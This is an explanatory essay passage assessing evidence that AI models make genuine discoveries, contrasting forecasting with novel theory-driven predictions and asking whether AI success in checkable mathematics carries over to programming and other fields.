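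Matching superforecasters would show good judgement about a wide range of subjects, but many forecasting questions resemble past ones. A model can estimate a government's chance of falling from how often similar governments fell. Forecasts are better evidence of discovery when they come from a new theory and contradict the old one. Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight was such a forecast, and astronomers could test it at the next suitable eclipse.

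### From mathematics to other subjects

The results in mathematics are the best evidence so far that models can answer questions whose answers nobody knew. They also span many branches of mathematics, and if one model can handle geometry, logic and the theory of computation from a single prompt, it isn't relying on a trick that works for only one kind of problem.

But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. The questions are precise and a computer can check a finished proof, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a vast number of problems. The model can also find many of its own mistakes while it works. Historians and doctors have no program that checks each step of an argument.

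Ability in mathematics doesn't always carry over even to programming, where tests can catch many mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering. It may still be very good at software engineering, so this shows only that the two abilities don't improve at the same rate.

Research also involves finding good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results a proof depends on) is often much harder than proving them. A model that proves a long theorem has to invent many lemmas, so it must have some of this ability. But Erdős had already chosen the theorem and Bloom had judged it worth proving.

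OpenAI's model may have posed some of the questions it answered. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this because they doubted whether anyone at the company would have thought of questions that were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did pose them, mathematicians could compare its questions with human ones without knowing which were which, and see over several years which led to more useful work.
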